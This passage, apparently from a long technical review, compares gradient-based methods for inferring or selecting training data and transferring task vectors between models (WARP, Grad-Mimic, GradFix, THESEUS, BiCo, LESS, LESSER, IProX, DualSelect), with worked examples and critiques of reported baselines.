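WARP's rescaling at each checkpoint makes this relationship less exact, but the softmax version still needs 15 gradient computations per example to get roughly what the baseline gets by running each model once. The projector can also use the pattern of scores along the line. But it is trained on 32 models with known mixtures, so a fair comparison would give the baseline a projector too.

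Using classes as domains may also make the task easier than it would be in practice. The setup implies that the models learned to predict those same classes, and a classifier trained mostly on sports articles will tend to predict "sports" too often. An outsider could probably estimate much of the mixture by counting predictions on a balanced set of articles, though Huang and colleagues did not try this. The same method would not work on a model trained on a mixture of code, books and web pages.

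### Why interpolated checkpoints beat real ones

With the projector, linearly interpolated checkpoints had lower error than the real ones on all four datasets for both models, even though the real checkpoints contain more information about the training run. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a "smoothness gap", in which random batches and learning rate changes make the real path noisier than the interpolated one.

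Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because spherical interpolation follows a smooth arc and did worse than the real checkpoints. (That result is itself surprising, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the arc and the line should nearly coincide.)

A likelier reason is that the direction to the fine-tuned model is the same from every point on the line, so each score measures alignment with the whole task vector. At a real checkpoint late in the run, the target direction covers only the remaining change, and a few batches may determine most of it. WARP's rescaling gives scores from this noisy late checkpoint as much influence as scores from an early one.

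Nishida and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they studied pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints per run. For most of the first 70,000 steps, at most about 1% of sampled training examples pushed the 1.4-billion-parameter model's weights away from their final values. Near the end of the run, at 143,000 steps, the share was 8% to 10%.

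They also found that literature was more closely aligned with the final weights early in training, while science and technology were more closely aligned later. They compared equal numbers of examples from each domain, so a domain's alignment can change for reasons other than its share of the data. This is a problem for the softmax version of WARP, which assumes that a higher score means a larger share. A projector could learn to correct for this if the models it was trained on went through the same kind of run as the model under study.

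### Other ways to infer the data

An outsider can also learn about fine-tuning data by running and comparing the two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that differences between the models' internal activations reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data, even when the models are processing unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the raw scores the models give each possible next token. Without a base model, an outsider can examine the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, or the text the model generates. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes methods of both kinds for estimating the data mixture.

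A language model's training mixture can also be estimated from its weights alone, without a base model or gradients. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, trained a second network, called a metanetwork, that takes a language model's weights as input. On tiny models trained on mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, it predicted the proportions with a mean error of 0.119, compared with 0.195 for an ordinary network that read the weights as one long list. Reordering a model's hidden units rearranges its weights without changing what it computes. The metanetwork is built to ignore such reordering, which largely explains its lower error. The language models had at most 150,000 weights, about a thousandth as many as GPT-2 small, and the method needs a large training set of models with known mixtures.

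## When the learner and the reference started from different weights

The order of a model's hidden units (its internal neurons) is arbitrary, so the metanetwork had to work regardless of that order. Grad-Mimic depends on the order because it subtracts each of the learner's weights from the reference weight in the same position, which only makes sense if that position has the same function in both networks. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly meet this condition, but separately trained networks usually don't.

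### Swapping two hidden units

Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, whose output is

$$\max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$$

A reference model with weights (1, −1) computes the absolute value of $x$. Its first unit responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones. Swapping the units changes the weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. The average of the two sets of weights is (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input.

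Suppose the learner is at (0.6, −0.2) and trains on the input 1. The correct label is 1, and a mislabelled copy of the example has the label 0.

| | Reference (1, −1) | Swapped reference (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Target direction | (0.4, −0.8) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Mimic score, correct label | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| Mimic score, wrong label | −0.54 | 0.96 |
| Excess loss, correct label | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Excess loss, wrong label | −0.64 | −0.64 |

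With the swapped reference, Grad-Mimic would favour the wrong label. RHO-LOSS and DRRho-CLIP don't have this problem because they use the excess loss, which stays the same because it depends only on what the reference computes. The mimic score approximates the excess loss only when the reference's weights are close to the learner's, and the swapped reference's weights are too far away.

Real networks have far more possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50. In the CLIP tests, Grad-Mimic compared a single matrix in the image encoder. One side of that matrix has 3,072 hidden units, which can be arranged in about $10^{9381}$ orders. Comparing only a classifier's last layer doesn't avoid the problem, because the features that feed it can come in any order.

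This also weakens the convergence theorem, which measures progress by the distance to a single optimum near the reference. Every optimum has an equivalent copy for each possible order of the hidden units, and a learner that started from different weights may be moving toward a different copy.

### Putting the units in the same order

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990, and Git Re-Basin is the best-known method for undoing it. If $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ and $P$ is a matrix that reorders its units, then

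$$W_\ell' = P\,W_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

gives a network that computes the same function. (The biases of layer $\ell$ need the same reordering.) The fastest version of the method looks for the order that brings one network's weights closest to the other's. It solves this one layer at a time as an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data.

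Ainsworth and colleagues judged the result by the "loss barrier", the highest loss on the straight line between two networks minus the two networks' average loss. Reordering removed the barrier between separately trained networks on handwritten digits, and between wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it cut the barrier by 67%. Reordering did not remove the barrier between narrow networks or between networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect.

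Averaging several reference models into one target takes even more care. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that Git Re-Basin's procedure for many models aligns each one to the average of the others, which may be a bad network. It proposes merging the models in pairs.

The failure early in training is a particular problem for Grad-Mimic because a learner that starts from scratch has not yet learned any features that the method can match to the reference's.

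### Why did Grad-Mimic still gain on CLIP?

Grad-Mimic improved the average score slightly even when CLIP trained from scratch. This is surprising given a finding by Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*. They compared two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Inputs that had similar activations in one model mostly had similar activations in the other, but the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, compared position by position, was extremely low. If Grad-Mimic's learner and reference differed in this way, the target direction should have been close to random.

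If the gain is more than chance, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **The learner adopts the reference's order.** At first its units have no settled roles. Re-weighting favours examples that push each unit toward the reference's unit in the same position, which could decide the order over a long run.
- **The two models started from the same weights after all.** Huang and colleagues followed DataComp's standard training protocol and don't give the random seeds of the CLIP runs. Two runs of the same code with the same seed can begin from identical weights, and some of the shared order might survive training.
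- **The gain doesn't depend on the reference.** The numerator of the mimic score is $\langle -g, \theta_{\text{ref}}\rangle + \langle g, \theta_t\rangle$, and the second term involves only the learner. It is positive when scaling up the learner's weights would raise the example's loss, which tends to happen on examples the learner gets wrong. A meaningless reference would therefore still leave a preference for such examples. Unequal shares might also help simply by making the steps longer or noisier.

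Ainsworth and colleagues mention a finding by Benzing and colleagues that a reordering computed at the end of training could also connect two networks at their random starting points. This suggests that the starting weights do much to determine the final order, which makes the second explanation more plausible and the first less so.

Two controls would separate the explanations. One is to shuffle the reference's hidden units, which preserves its function and the size of its weights. The other is to replace the reference's matrix with random numbers of the same overall size. The predictions are:

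| Explanation | Shuffled reference | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The learner adopts the reference's order | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Both started from the same weights | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| The gain doesn't depend on the reference | Gain remains | Gain remains |

If the gain persisted under both controls, a developer could shuffle the shares within each batch to test whether it matters which examples get the large shares. Huang and colleagues report none of these controls, and nobody else appears to have published them.

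The closest published test used five reference models with different random seeds on image datasets with half the labels wrong. Huang and colleagues describe these references as lying in distinct regions of weight space. But the references almost certainly shared their pretrained layers and differed mainly in the new last layer, because a ViT-B/16 could hardly learn to recognise the textures in DTD, one of these datasets, from 1,900 images without pretraining. Their features would then be in the same order. Across the five references, the learner's accuracy stayed between 75.6% and 76.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but ranged from 50.7% to 53.5% on DTD. In a separate test, ordinary training reached 47.7% on DTD, so the best seed gave almost twice the gain of the worst.

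Huang and colleagues also added random noise to the reference's weights, and Grad-Mimic still beat ordinary training when the noise was heavy. The original direction is still present under the noise, so this test is not equivalent to using a random direction.

The best evidence that the direction carries information on CLIP is that the top-scoring pairs overlapped with the reference's training data more than a random selection did. A random direction would be unlikely to produce this extra overlap. However, Huang and colleagues trained both models themselves in that test, so the two models are more likely to have started from the same weights.

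### GradFix: checking a direction against the new model's gradient

A related problem arises when a developer has fine-tuned a model for some task and a new version of the pretrained model comes out. The old task vector contains the changes made by fine-tuning, but its coordinates may not match the new model's. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, which uses the new model's gradient to decide which coordinates of the task vector to keep, without trying to reorder the units.

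Let $\tau$ be the old task vector and $g$ the gradient of the new model's loss on the task, computed before any fine-tuning. (In this part $\tau$ is not a temperature.) GradFix keeps $\tau_i$ if it has the same sign as $-g_i$ and sets it to zero otherwise. It then multiplies the resulting vector by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the new model's weights.

GradFix is nearly the reverse of Grad-Mimic. The mimic score sums products of the form $-g_i v_i$ over all coordinates to rate a training example, while GradFix uses the sign of each product $-g_i\tau_i$ separately to assess that coordinate of the direction.

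The method comes with a short proof that the change lowers the loss. Write $m_i$ for 1 if GradFix keeps coordinate $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\delta$ for the resulting change in the weights. For a small change, the new loss is approximately

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \langle g, \delta\rangle, \qquad \langle g, \delta\rangle = -\alpha\sum_i m_i\,|g_i|\,|\tau_i| \le 0$$

Each kept coordinate has the opposite sign to the gradient, so no term in the sum can raise the loss.

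For example, let $\tau = (3, -2, 1)$ and $g = (-1, -2, 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, adding the whole task vector would change the loss by about 0.1 × (−3 + 4 + 0.5) = +0.15. GradFix keeps only the first coordinate, so the predicted change is −0.3.

The guarantee holds only when $\alpha$ is small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. It applies to any vector, including a random one, so it can't explain why an old task vector would be especially useful.

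### Voting on the signs

The proof uses the gradient over the full dataset, but a developer with that much data could simply fine-tune the new model. GradFix therefore estimates each sign from a few labelled examples by majority vote. If one example's gradient has the right sign with probability $p > 1/2$, and the $N$ examples are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{the vote is right}) \ge 1 - \exp\!\big(-2N(p - \tfrac12)^2\big)$$

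With 20 examples and 70% agreement, the exponent is −2 × 20 × 0.04 = −1.6, and the bound is about 0.80. The exact probability is 0.95, so the bound is conservative. At 55% agreement, the bound falls to 0.10 and the exact probability to 0.59.

Rinaldi and colleagues prove that $p$ exceeds 1/2 by assuming that the noise in each gradient is symmetric around zero. If the noise is lopsided, the vote can give the wrong sign however many examples there are. For example, if nine examples in ten have a gradient of −0.1 and the tenth has +2, the average is +0.11 but the vote is negative. In practice, voting still beat taking the sign of the average gradient at every strength tested, probably because a few extreme examples can't dominate the vote.

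### GradFix results

The vision tests used CLIP models pretrained on two different datasets, and five tasks ranging from satellite photographs to traffic signs. The language test moved task vectors from T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5, a version trained to follow instructions, on five tasks about the relation between two sentences. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | T5-base |
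|---|---|---|---|
| New model, unchanged | 54.45 | 58.53 | 43.51 |
| Plain addition of the task vector | 54.78 | 58.99 | 42.12 |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, 1 example per class | 59.89 | 65.89 | Not reported |
| GradFix, 1 example per class | 64.45 | 69.72 | Not reported |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, 50 per class | 66.26 | 75.25 | 42.33 |
| GradFix, 50 per class | 68.15 | 74.27 | 58.48 |
| GradFix with signs from the fully fine-tuned model | 85.71 | 88.19 | 65.86 |
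| Full fine-tuning | 94.73 | 95.31 | 89.40 |

Adding the reference's update to the learner unchanged had almost no effect. On ViT-B/16, GradFix closed about a quarter of the gap to full fine-tuning with one example per class, and a third with 50 examples per class. It also closed a third of the gap on T5, where the starting model performed close to chance on all five tasks.

The comparison with few-shot fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because that baseline took only a single AdamW step with a fixed learning rate. GradFix's strength was chosen on a validation set, so it also used more labelled data than the few examples behind the votes. Even so, the single step overtook GradFix on ViT-L/14 at 20 examples per class and stayed ahead at 50. An ordinary few-shot run with many steps would be a stronger baseline. GradFix takes about 4,000 times less computation than full fine-tuning,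 by the paper's estimate.

Rinaldi and colleagues ran the kind of controls that Grad-Mimic lacks. Replacing the gradient's signs with random ones gave 54.50%, about the same as the unchanged model. Replacing the task vector with random numbers of the same mean and spread, then masking them with the real gradient signs, gave 54.79%. So both the gradient and the task vector seem to matter. The second result is a little odd, because a first AdamW step also moves each weight by nearly the same amount against its gradient's sign, and that step gained 5 points. The random vector may have needed a different strength.

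Another variant kept the size of every coordinate in the task vector but took all the signs from the gradient. With one example per class, it reached 64.18%, almost the same as GradFix. The old task vector therefore seems useful mainly for determining which weights to change and by how much, while its signs add little.

Rinaldi and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the sizes of weight changes don't transfer between models. Their evidence is a variant that multiplied each coordinate by $\tanh(\tau_i\rho_i)$ when the signs agreed, where $\rho$ was either the negative gradient or the true task vector. In both cases it did little better than the unchanged model. But with their learning rate and 2,000 steps, fine-tuning can move a weight by only about 0.01, so with the true task vector the product is at most about 0.0001, and the variant shrank every change at least ten-thousandfold.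 That would explain its failure whether or not sizes transfer.

### Moving a direction between models of different sizes

Both the mimic score and GradFix need matching coordinates, so neither can compare layers of different shapes. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to guide a smaller model with a larger one, such as a ViT-B/16 with a ViT-L/14. However, the examples their filter selects can already be used to train a learner of any size. They ranked CIFAR-100 examples with a ViT-B/16 reference and dropped the lowest-scoring 20%. A ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/14 trained on the rest each matched the accuracy they reached with the full dataset.

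Two methods from 2026 transfer the direction itself. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, introduced THESEUS, which aligns models by their activations. Both models process the same inputs. For each layer, $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the activations of the source and target models, with one row per token. THESEUS then finds the matrix $R$ that brings $X_AR$ closest to $X_B$ without stretching or squashing anything:

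$$X_A^{\top}X_B = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = UV^{\top}$$

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix. Swapping two units is a special case of such an $R$, but $R$ can also blend units together, and it doesn't have to be square. With one matrix for a layer's inputs and another for its outputs, the transferred task vector is

$$\hat\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}$$

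(The THESEUS paper prints the transposes the other way round, which doesn't fit the shapes of its matrices.)

BiCo, by Son and colleagues, uses the same formula but estimates $R_{\text{out}}$ from gradients. In a linear layer, each example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. A task vector is built from these products, so it makes sense to align its input side with activations and its output side with gradients. In a test between two ViT-B/16 models, the average was 79.66% with BiCo and 69.03% with THESEUS. BiCo needs labels to compute the gradients, whereas THESEUS needs only the inputs for its alignment.

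Son and colleagues tested both methods across model sizes. They averaged the vision results over eight tasks and used 100 images for the alignment. In the T5 test, they froze each model and trained a new last layer on 200 examples, except in the full fine-tuning column.

| Source and target | Target unchanged | THESEUS | BiCo | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to a wider version | 57.66% | 61.47% | 76.54% | 92.90% |
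| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | 72.96% | 74.95% | 83.18% | 94.74% |
| T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large | 71.10% | 74.83% | 76.11% | 86.84% |

(The BiCo paper gives 70.29% for the unchanged ViT-L/14, but the eight scores it lists average 72.96%, so BiCo's gain there is 10 points and not 13.)

THESEUS did better in its own paper, going from a baseline of 58.76% to 69.48% on the wider ViT-B/16. That run used 1,600 images and a tuned strength, while Son and colleagues tuned nothing. A random update sent through the same alignment gained less than half a point, so the gain came from the task vector. Rinaldi and colleagues also found that THESEUS works at full strength without tuning, whereas GradFix at full strength fell to 54.54%, below the unchanged model's 60.31%.

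The T5 result is the closest to what Huang and colleagues left open, because the direction comes from the larger model. A developer could easily combine it with Grad-Mimic by adding the transferred task vector to the smaller model's pretrained weights, using the result as the reference, and fine-tuning the smaller model on noisy data with mimic scores. Ranking examples would require a less accurate direction than adding it to the weights does. Nobody appears to have tried this combination. It wouldn't work for a learner trained from scratch, because the learner's activations are not yet meaningful when the alignment has to be computed.

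## Taking the direction from chosen examples: LESS and LESSER

A developer without suitable reference weights can take the target direction from a small set of examples of the task the finished model should do well, with answers the developer is sure of. The developer computes the gradient on these examples and prefers training data whose gradients point the same way.

If the learner takes a step on a training example with gradient $g$, its loss on a trusted example with gradient $g'$ changes by approximately

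$$-\eta\,\langle g, g'\rangle$$

In the two-weight example from the first section, the learner's weights are (1, 1), the good example has gradient (−8, −4), and the mislabelled one has gradient (6, 12). A trusted example with input (1, 0) and label 2 has gradient (−2, 0). The inner products of this gradient with the other two are 16 and −12. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on the good example should lower the trusted loss by 0.16, and training on the mislabelled one should raise it by 0.12. The actual changes are −0.15 and +0.12.

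This is closely related to the mimic score. If the developer made a reference model by moving the learner one step along $-g'$, the mimic score would be $\langle g, g'\rangle / \lVert g'\rVert$. But a downloaded reference model reflects a long training run, while $g'$ reflects only the learner's current errors on a few examples. A trusted example with input (0, 1) and label 1 would give no direction, because the learner already gets it right.

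In return, the order of the hidden units no longer matters. Both gradients come from the same model, so swapping two units reorders both gradients' entries in the same way and leaves their inner product unchanged.

### How LESS works

TracIn, an earlier method, used these inner products to find mislabelled training data. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted them to choose fine-tuning data for language models. They searched about 270,000 prompt-response pairs for the 5% that would help most with one target task.

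The gradients depend on the weights at which LESS computes them. Ideally, these would be the weights the learner passes through while training on the selected data, but LESS hasn't selected that data yet. It therefore begins with a warm-up, training the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and saving a checkpoint after each.

Gradients of a model with 7 billion weights would be far too large to store for every example. LESS therefore uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This reduces each gradient to less than 2% of the model's size, and a random projection then shrinks it to 8,192 numbers.

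The score also allows for the optimizer. Because Adam rescales each weight's step, a training example does not move the model exactly against its own gradient. LESS replaces the training gradient with $\Gamma$, the step direction Adam would compute from it, and keeps the plain gradient for the trusted example:

$$\text{score}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

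Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the trusted one, $\theta_i$ the weights after pass $i$ of the warm-up, and $\eta_i$ the average learning rate in that pass. Xia and colleagues chose the cosine because the plain inner product strongly favoured short responses and produced worse models. A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and this average tends to have a smaller norm when the response is longer.

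If the target has several subtasks, LESS averages the trusted gradients within each subtask and gives each training example its highest score across the subtasks. It then keeps the top 5% of examples.

### Choosing data for another model

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on multiple-choice questions (MMLU), question answering in nine languages (TyDiQA) and reasoning problems (BBH). They also used the gradients of Llama-2-7B to select data for a larger model, Llama-2-13B, and for one from a different family, Mistral-7B. These are the average scores on the three tests:

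| Learner | All data | Random 5% | LESS, learner's own gradients | LESS, Llama-2-7B's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.6 | 46.0 | 49.3 | Same as own |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

With the learner's own gradients, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on all the data in five. Gradients from another model worked at least as well on average. Xia and colleagues point out that this only requires the inner products between examples' gradients to be similar in the two models. Grad-Mimic, by contrast, requires the weights to correspond. Even Pythia-14M, which is too small to solve the test problems, selected useful data for larger Pythia models.

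LESS can also find relevant examples that simple text matching misses. Given one Bengali question-answering example, a word-frequency method chose Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS chose an English example that, like the target task, required answering from a supplied passage.

### How stable the selection is

The warm-up matters a lot. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and used the original Llama-2-7B's gradients, the average score was 46.2, about the same as with random data. This test also left out the Adam adjustment, which needs the optimizer's running averages from the warm-up. *Let the Target Select for Itself* reports that the choice of warm-up data matters too. Across six warm-up runs, any two lists of the top 500 examples overlapped by 7% to 67%, and the resulting TyDiQA scores ranged from 57.4 to 62.6.

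Within a single warm-up run, the rankings are much more stable. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reused training gradients from 40 steps earlier and recomputed only those of the trusted examples. The rank correlation with full recomputation was 0.95 to 0.99, but the top tenth missed 10% to 22% of the examples that full recomputation placed there. Recomputing the gradients of the top 30% recovered all the missed examples and was about 3.5 times faster than full recomputation.

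A good ranking can still produce a bad training set. LESS scores each example separately, so two copies of a useful example both get a high score. Su and colleagues selected 1,000 examples from a pool that was half school mathematics and half general instructions, with mathematics as the target. The top 1,000 were all mathematics problems, yet training on them gave a test score 13 points lower than training on a random selection. Selecting by the same kind of scores, but with quotas for data source and prompt length, gave a result 12 points above random. Both differences are large compared with the variation from retraining on a fixed selection, which had a standard deviation of about 4 points. SELECT had the same problem with plain top-$k$ ranking, for much the same reason.

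### Smaller models as proxies

Gradients from one model can be used to select training data for another, so a developer can save computation by scoring the pool with a small model. This proxy is usually a smaller release from the learner's family, but such releases come in only a few sizes and their gradients may differ from the learner's. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced IProX, which builds the proxy by compressing the learner.

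IProX replaces a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two thin matrices, $\hat W = AB$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an inner dimension of 1,024 halves the number of weights. Ordinary compression would keep $\hat W$ as close as possible to $W$, but IProX instead minimizes

$$\big\lVert C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-\hat W)\,C_h^{1/2} \big\rVert^2$$

where $C_h$ measures how large the layer's inputs are in each direction and $C_\delta$ measures how sensitive the loss is to each direction of its output. This keeps the parts of $W$ that have the most effect on the gradients. A short training run then brings the proxy's gradients and outputs closer to the learner's.

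| Learner | Selection by the learner itself | Smaller released model | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

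These are averages over the same three tests as before. The IProX proxy is smaller than the released model only in the Qwen3 row, where the gain is 0.4 points. In the other rows, some of the gain may come from the proxy's larger size. On Llama3.2-3B, scoring took about 90 minutes with the learner, 40 with the 1B model, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the proxy.

The largest proxies gave better results than the learner's own gradients on three of the four models. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes find data that generalizes better. The differences may also be noise. Either way, matching the learner's gradients more closely doesn't guarantee a better selection.

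### LESSER: gradients from a forward pass

LESSER keeps the full model and computes only the output layer's gradient. This layer multiplies the final hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. If the correct token is $y_t$ and $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0 elsewhere, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(\text{softmax}(Wh_t) - e_{y_t}\big)\,h_t^{\top}$$

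The bracket is the model's prediction error. A forward pass produces both the error and the hidden state, so there is no need to backpropagate the error to the earlier layers. In supervised fine-tuning, the weights $\alpha_t$ select the response tokens. In reinforcement learning, they also depend on how much better or worse a response scored than the model's other responses to the same problem.

Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "truck", the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the correct word is "dog". The error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). If the hidden state is (1, 2), the gradient for the "dog" row of $W$ is (−0.8, −1.6). A training step in the opposite direction raises the score of "dog" in similar contexts.

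For two single tokens with errors $r$ and $r'$ and hidden states $h$ and $h'$, the inner product of the gradients is

$$\langle r, r'\rangle\,\langle h, h'\rangle$$

Two tokens match well when the model makes a similar error in a similar context. If the same context appears again with "cat" as the correct word, the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the inner product is −0.36 × 5 = −1.8. RDS+, which compares only hidden states, would treat the two contexts as a perfect match.

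LESSER projects the error to 64 numbers and the hidden state to 128 before multiplying them, which gives 8,192 numbers per example. For Llama-2-7B, this avoids forming the full gradient, which has 131 million numbers.

### What the saving consists of

LESSER needs 9.7 times less computation than LESS to extract the gradients for supervised fine-tuning. A factor of 4 comes from using one checkpoint instead of four, and the remaining factor of about 2.4 from skipping backpropagation and using a projection that takes less computation. Scoring a pool of 197,196 examples on one GPU would take 3.2 hours with LESSER and 56.2 hours with LESS, extrapolating from 10,000 examples. These figures exclude the warm-up run, which only LESS needs.

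For reinforcement learning, the comparison is with GradAlign, which uses full gradients at a single checkpoint. The compute saving is 3.0-fold, because a forward and backward pass together take about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone. In one round of selection, scoring time fell from 63 minutes to 18. Both methods also have to generate the responses they score.

These are the average results at 10,000 selected examples over four learners from 3 to 7 billion parameters, calculated from the scores in *LESSER*:

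| Selection | TyDiQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Codex | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESSER | 63.8 | 33.4 | 52.7 | 65.7 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| LESS | 64.4 | 33.9 | 53.7 | 64.2 | 57.2 | 54.7 |
| RDS+ | 60.5 | 33.9 | 54.8 | 65.9 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| Random | 61.9 | 33.6 | 50.6 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 53.6 |

LESSER nearly matches LESS, but random selection is also within about a point of both. The gradient methods have a clear advantage only on TyDiQA, and selection by hidden states did better on GSM8K's mathematics problems. LESSER uses a different layer and checkpoint from LESS and omits the Adam adjustment, so the comparison can't isolate how much leaving out layers lowers performance, or explain why the original weights work for LESSER when they gave LESS almost no gain over random data.

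The results for reinforcement learning are stronger. In one test, half of the 512 candidate problems had random rewards, and each method selected 128 problems. LESSER selected 38 with random rewards, full gradients selected 35, and a random choice would select about 64. A common rule of thumb, choosing problems that the model seemed to solve about half the time, selected 111, because random rewards make any problem seem to be solved about that often. In a longer test on number puzzles, LESSER and full gradients reached the same final accuracy.

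### Different rankings, similar batches

Ranking individual examples by the output layer gives a rather different order from ranking them by the whole network. At the original weights, the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.52 over 20 combinations of model and task. Adding half of the network's other layers raised the median only to 0.65. For Llama-2-7B, LESS and LESSER each selected 5,000 examples per task and had between 214 and 505 in common, compared with about 127 expected by chance.

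Training uses batches, however, and the average gradients of two batches can point in similar directions even when the gradients of individual examples don't. If each example's gradient is a shared component plus a remainder unrelated to the others, averaging 128 of them shrinks the remainder by a factor of about 11 and leaves the shared component unchanged.

Even random batches have gradients with a median cosine of 0.81, so raw cosines would overstate this agreement. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after subtracting their average, (10, 0). LESSER's comparison therefore first subtracts the expected gradient of a random batch. The median agreement with LESS batches was then 0.29 for LESSER batches, 0.03 for RDS+ batches and about zero for random ones. The 0.29 is substantial, since two separate batches from the same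 LESS selection had an agreement of only 0.53.

This explains why LESSER behaves like LESS, but not how well either works. RDS+ batches had almost nothing in common with LESS batches by this measure, yet models trained on the two had nearly the same average score. Aligning gradients seems to be one of several ways to choose useful data.

Huang and colleagues found that the choice of layer made little difference to Grad-Mimic, which is at least consistent with these results. For a classifier, Grad-Mimic's last-layer score also needs only a forward pass, since it depends on the same prediction errors and hidden features.

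### Correcting the update itself

If no example in the pool points toward the target, selection and re-weighting can't help, but a developer can add the trusted direction to the update.

In *n-Reference Transfer Learning for Saliency Prediction*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2020) used trusted examples to guide the training of models that predict where people look in an image. They wanted a model for web pages but had only 1, 5 or 10 trusted screenshots, along with 10,000 photographs for training. At each step, they compared the gradients on the photographs and the screenshots. If the angle between the two was more than 90 degrees, they adjusted the photograph gradient to raise its cosine with the screenshot gradient. They applied this correction only to the last layer, and afterwards fine-tuned the model on the same screenshots.

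The correction raised the final score from 1.473 to 1.508 with one screenshot and from 1.629 to 1.644 with ten, on a standard measure where higher is better. Collecting nine more screenshots helped much more than the correction did. Correcting every gradient, whatever its angle, gave the best model before fine-tuning but a worse one afterwards. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the single screenshot.

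Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, applied the idea to language models that lose some of their safety training during fine-tuning. Their method, DualSelect, uses

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient on prompts paired with safe responses, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction. The update lowers the loss on those responses, to a first approximation, if $\langle g_{\text{final}}, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$ is positive, which requires

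$$\rho > -\frac{\langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}$$

For example, if the task gradient is (−1, 2) and the reference gradient is (2, 0), $\rho$ has to exceed 0.5. At 0.2, the update is (−0.6, 2) and still works against the safe responses, though less than the task gradient alone does.

Once per pass through the data, DualSelect picks the 10% of safe responses that the model currently fits worst and that conflict most with the task. In each batch, it also drops the task examples that have both a high loss and poor agreement with the reference gradient, keeping about 90% of the text.

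An automatic judge compared the resulting Llama-3-8B with an ordinarily fine-tuned copy and preferred DualSelect's answers on safety 88.0% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the best competing method. The rate of successful attacks fell from 52.8% to 15.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Training took 1.34 times as long. The preference rate was still 80.8% with randomly chosen safe responses and the same task examples, so the choice of references accounts for only a small part of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

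Adding $\rho\,g_{\text{ref}}$ has nearly the same effect as adding the safe responses to the training data with a weight of $\rho$. The two are not identical because DualSelect reuses each reference gradient for a whole pass. In effect, the model trains on the trusted examples, whereas in LESS they only influence the choice of other data.

### Trusted examples or trusted weights

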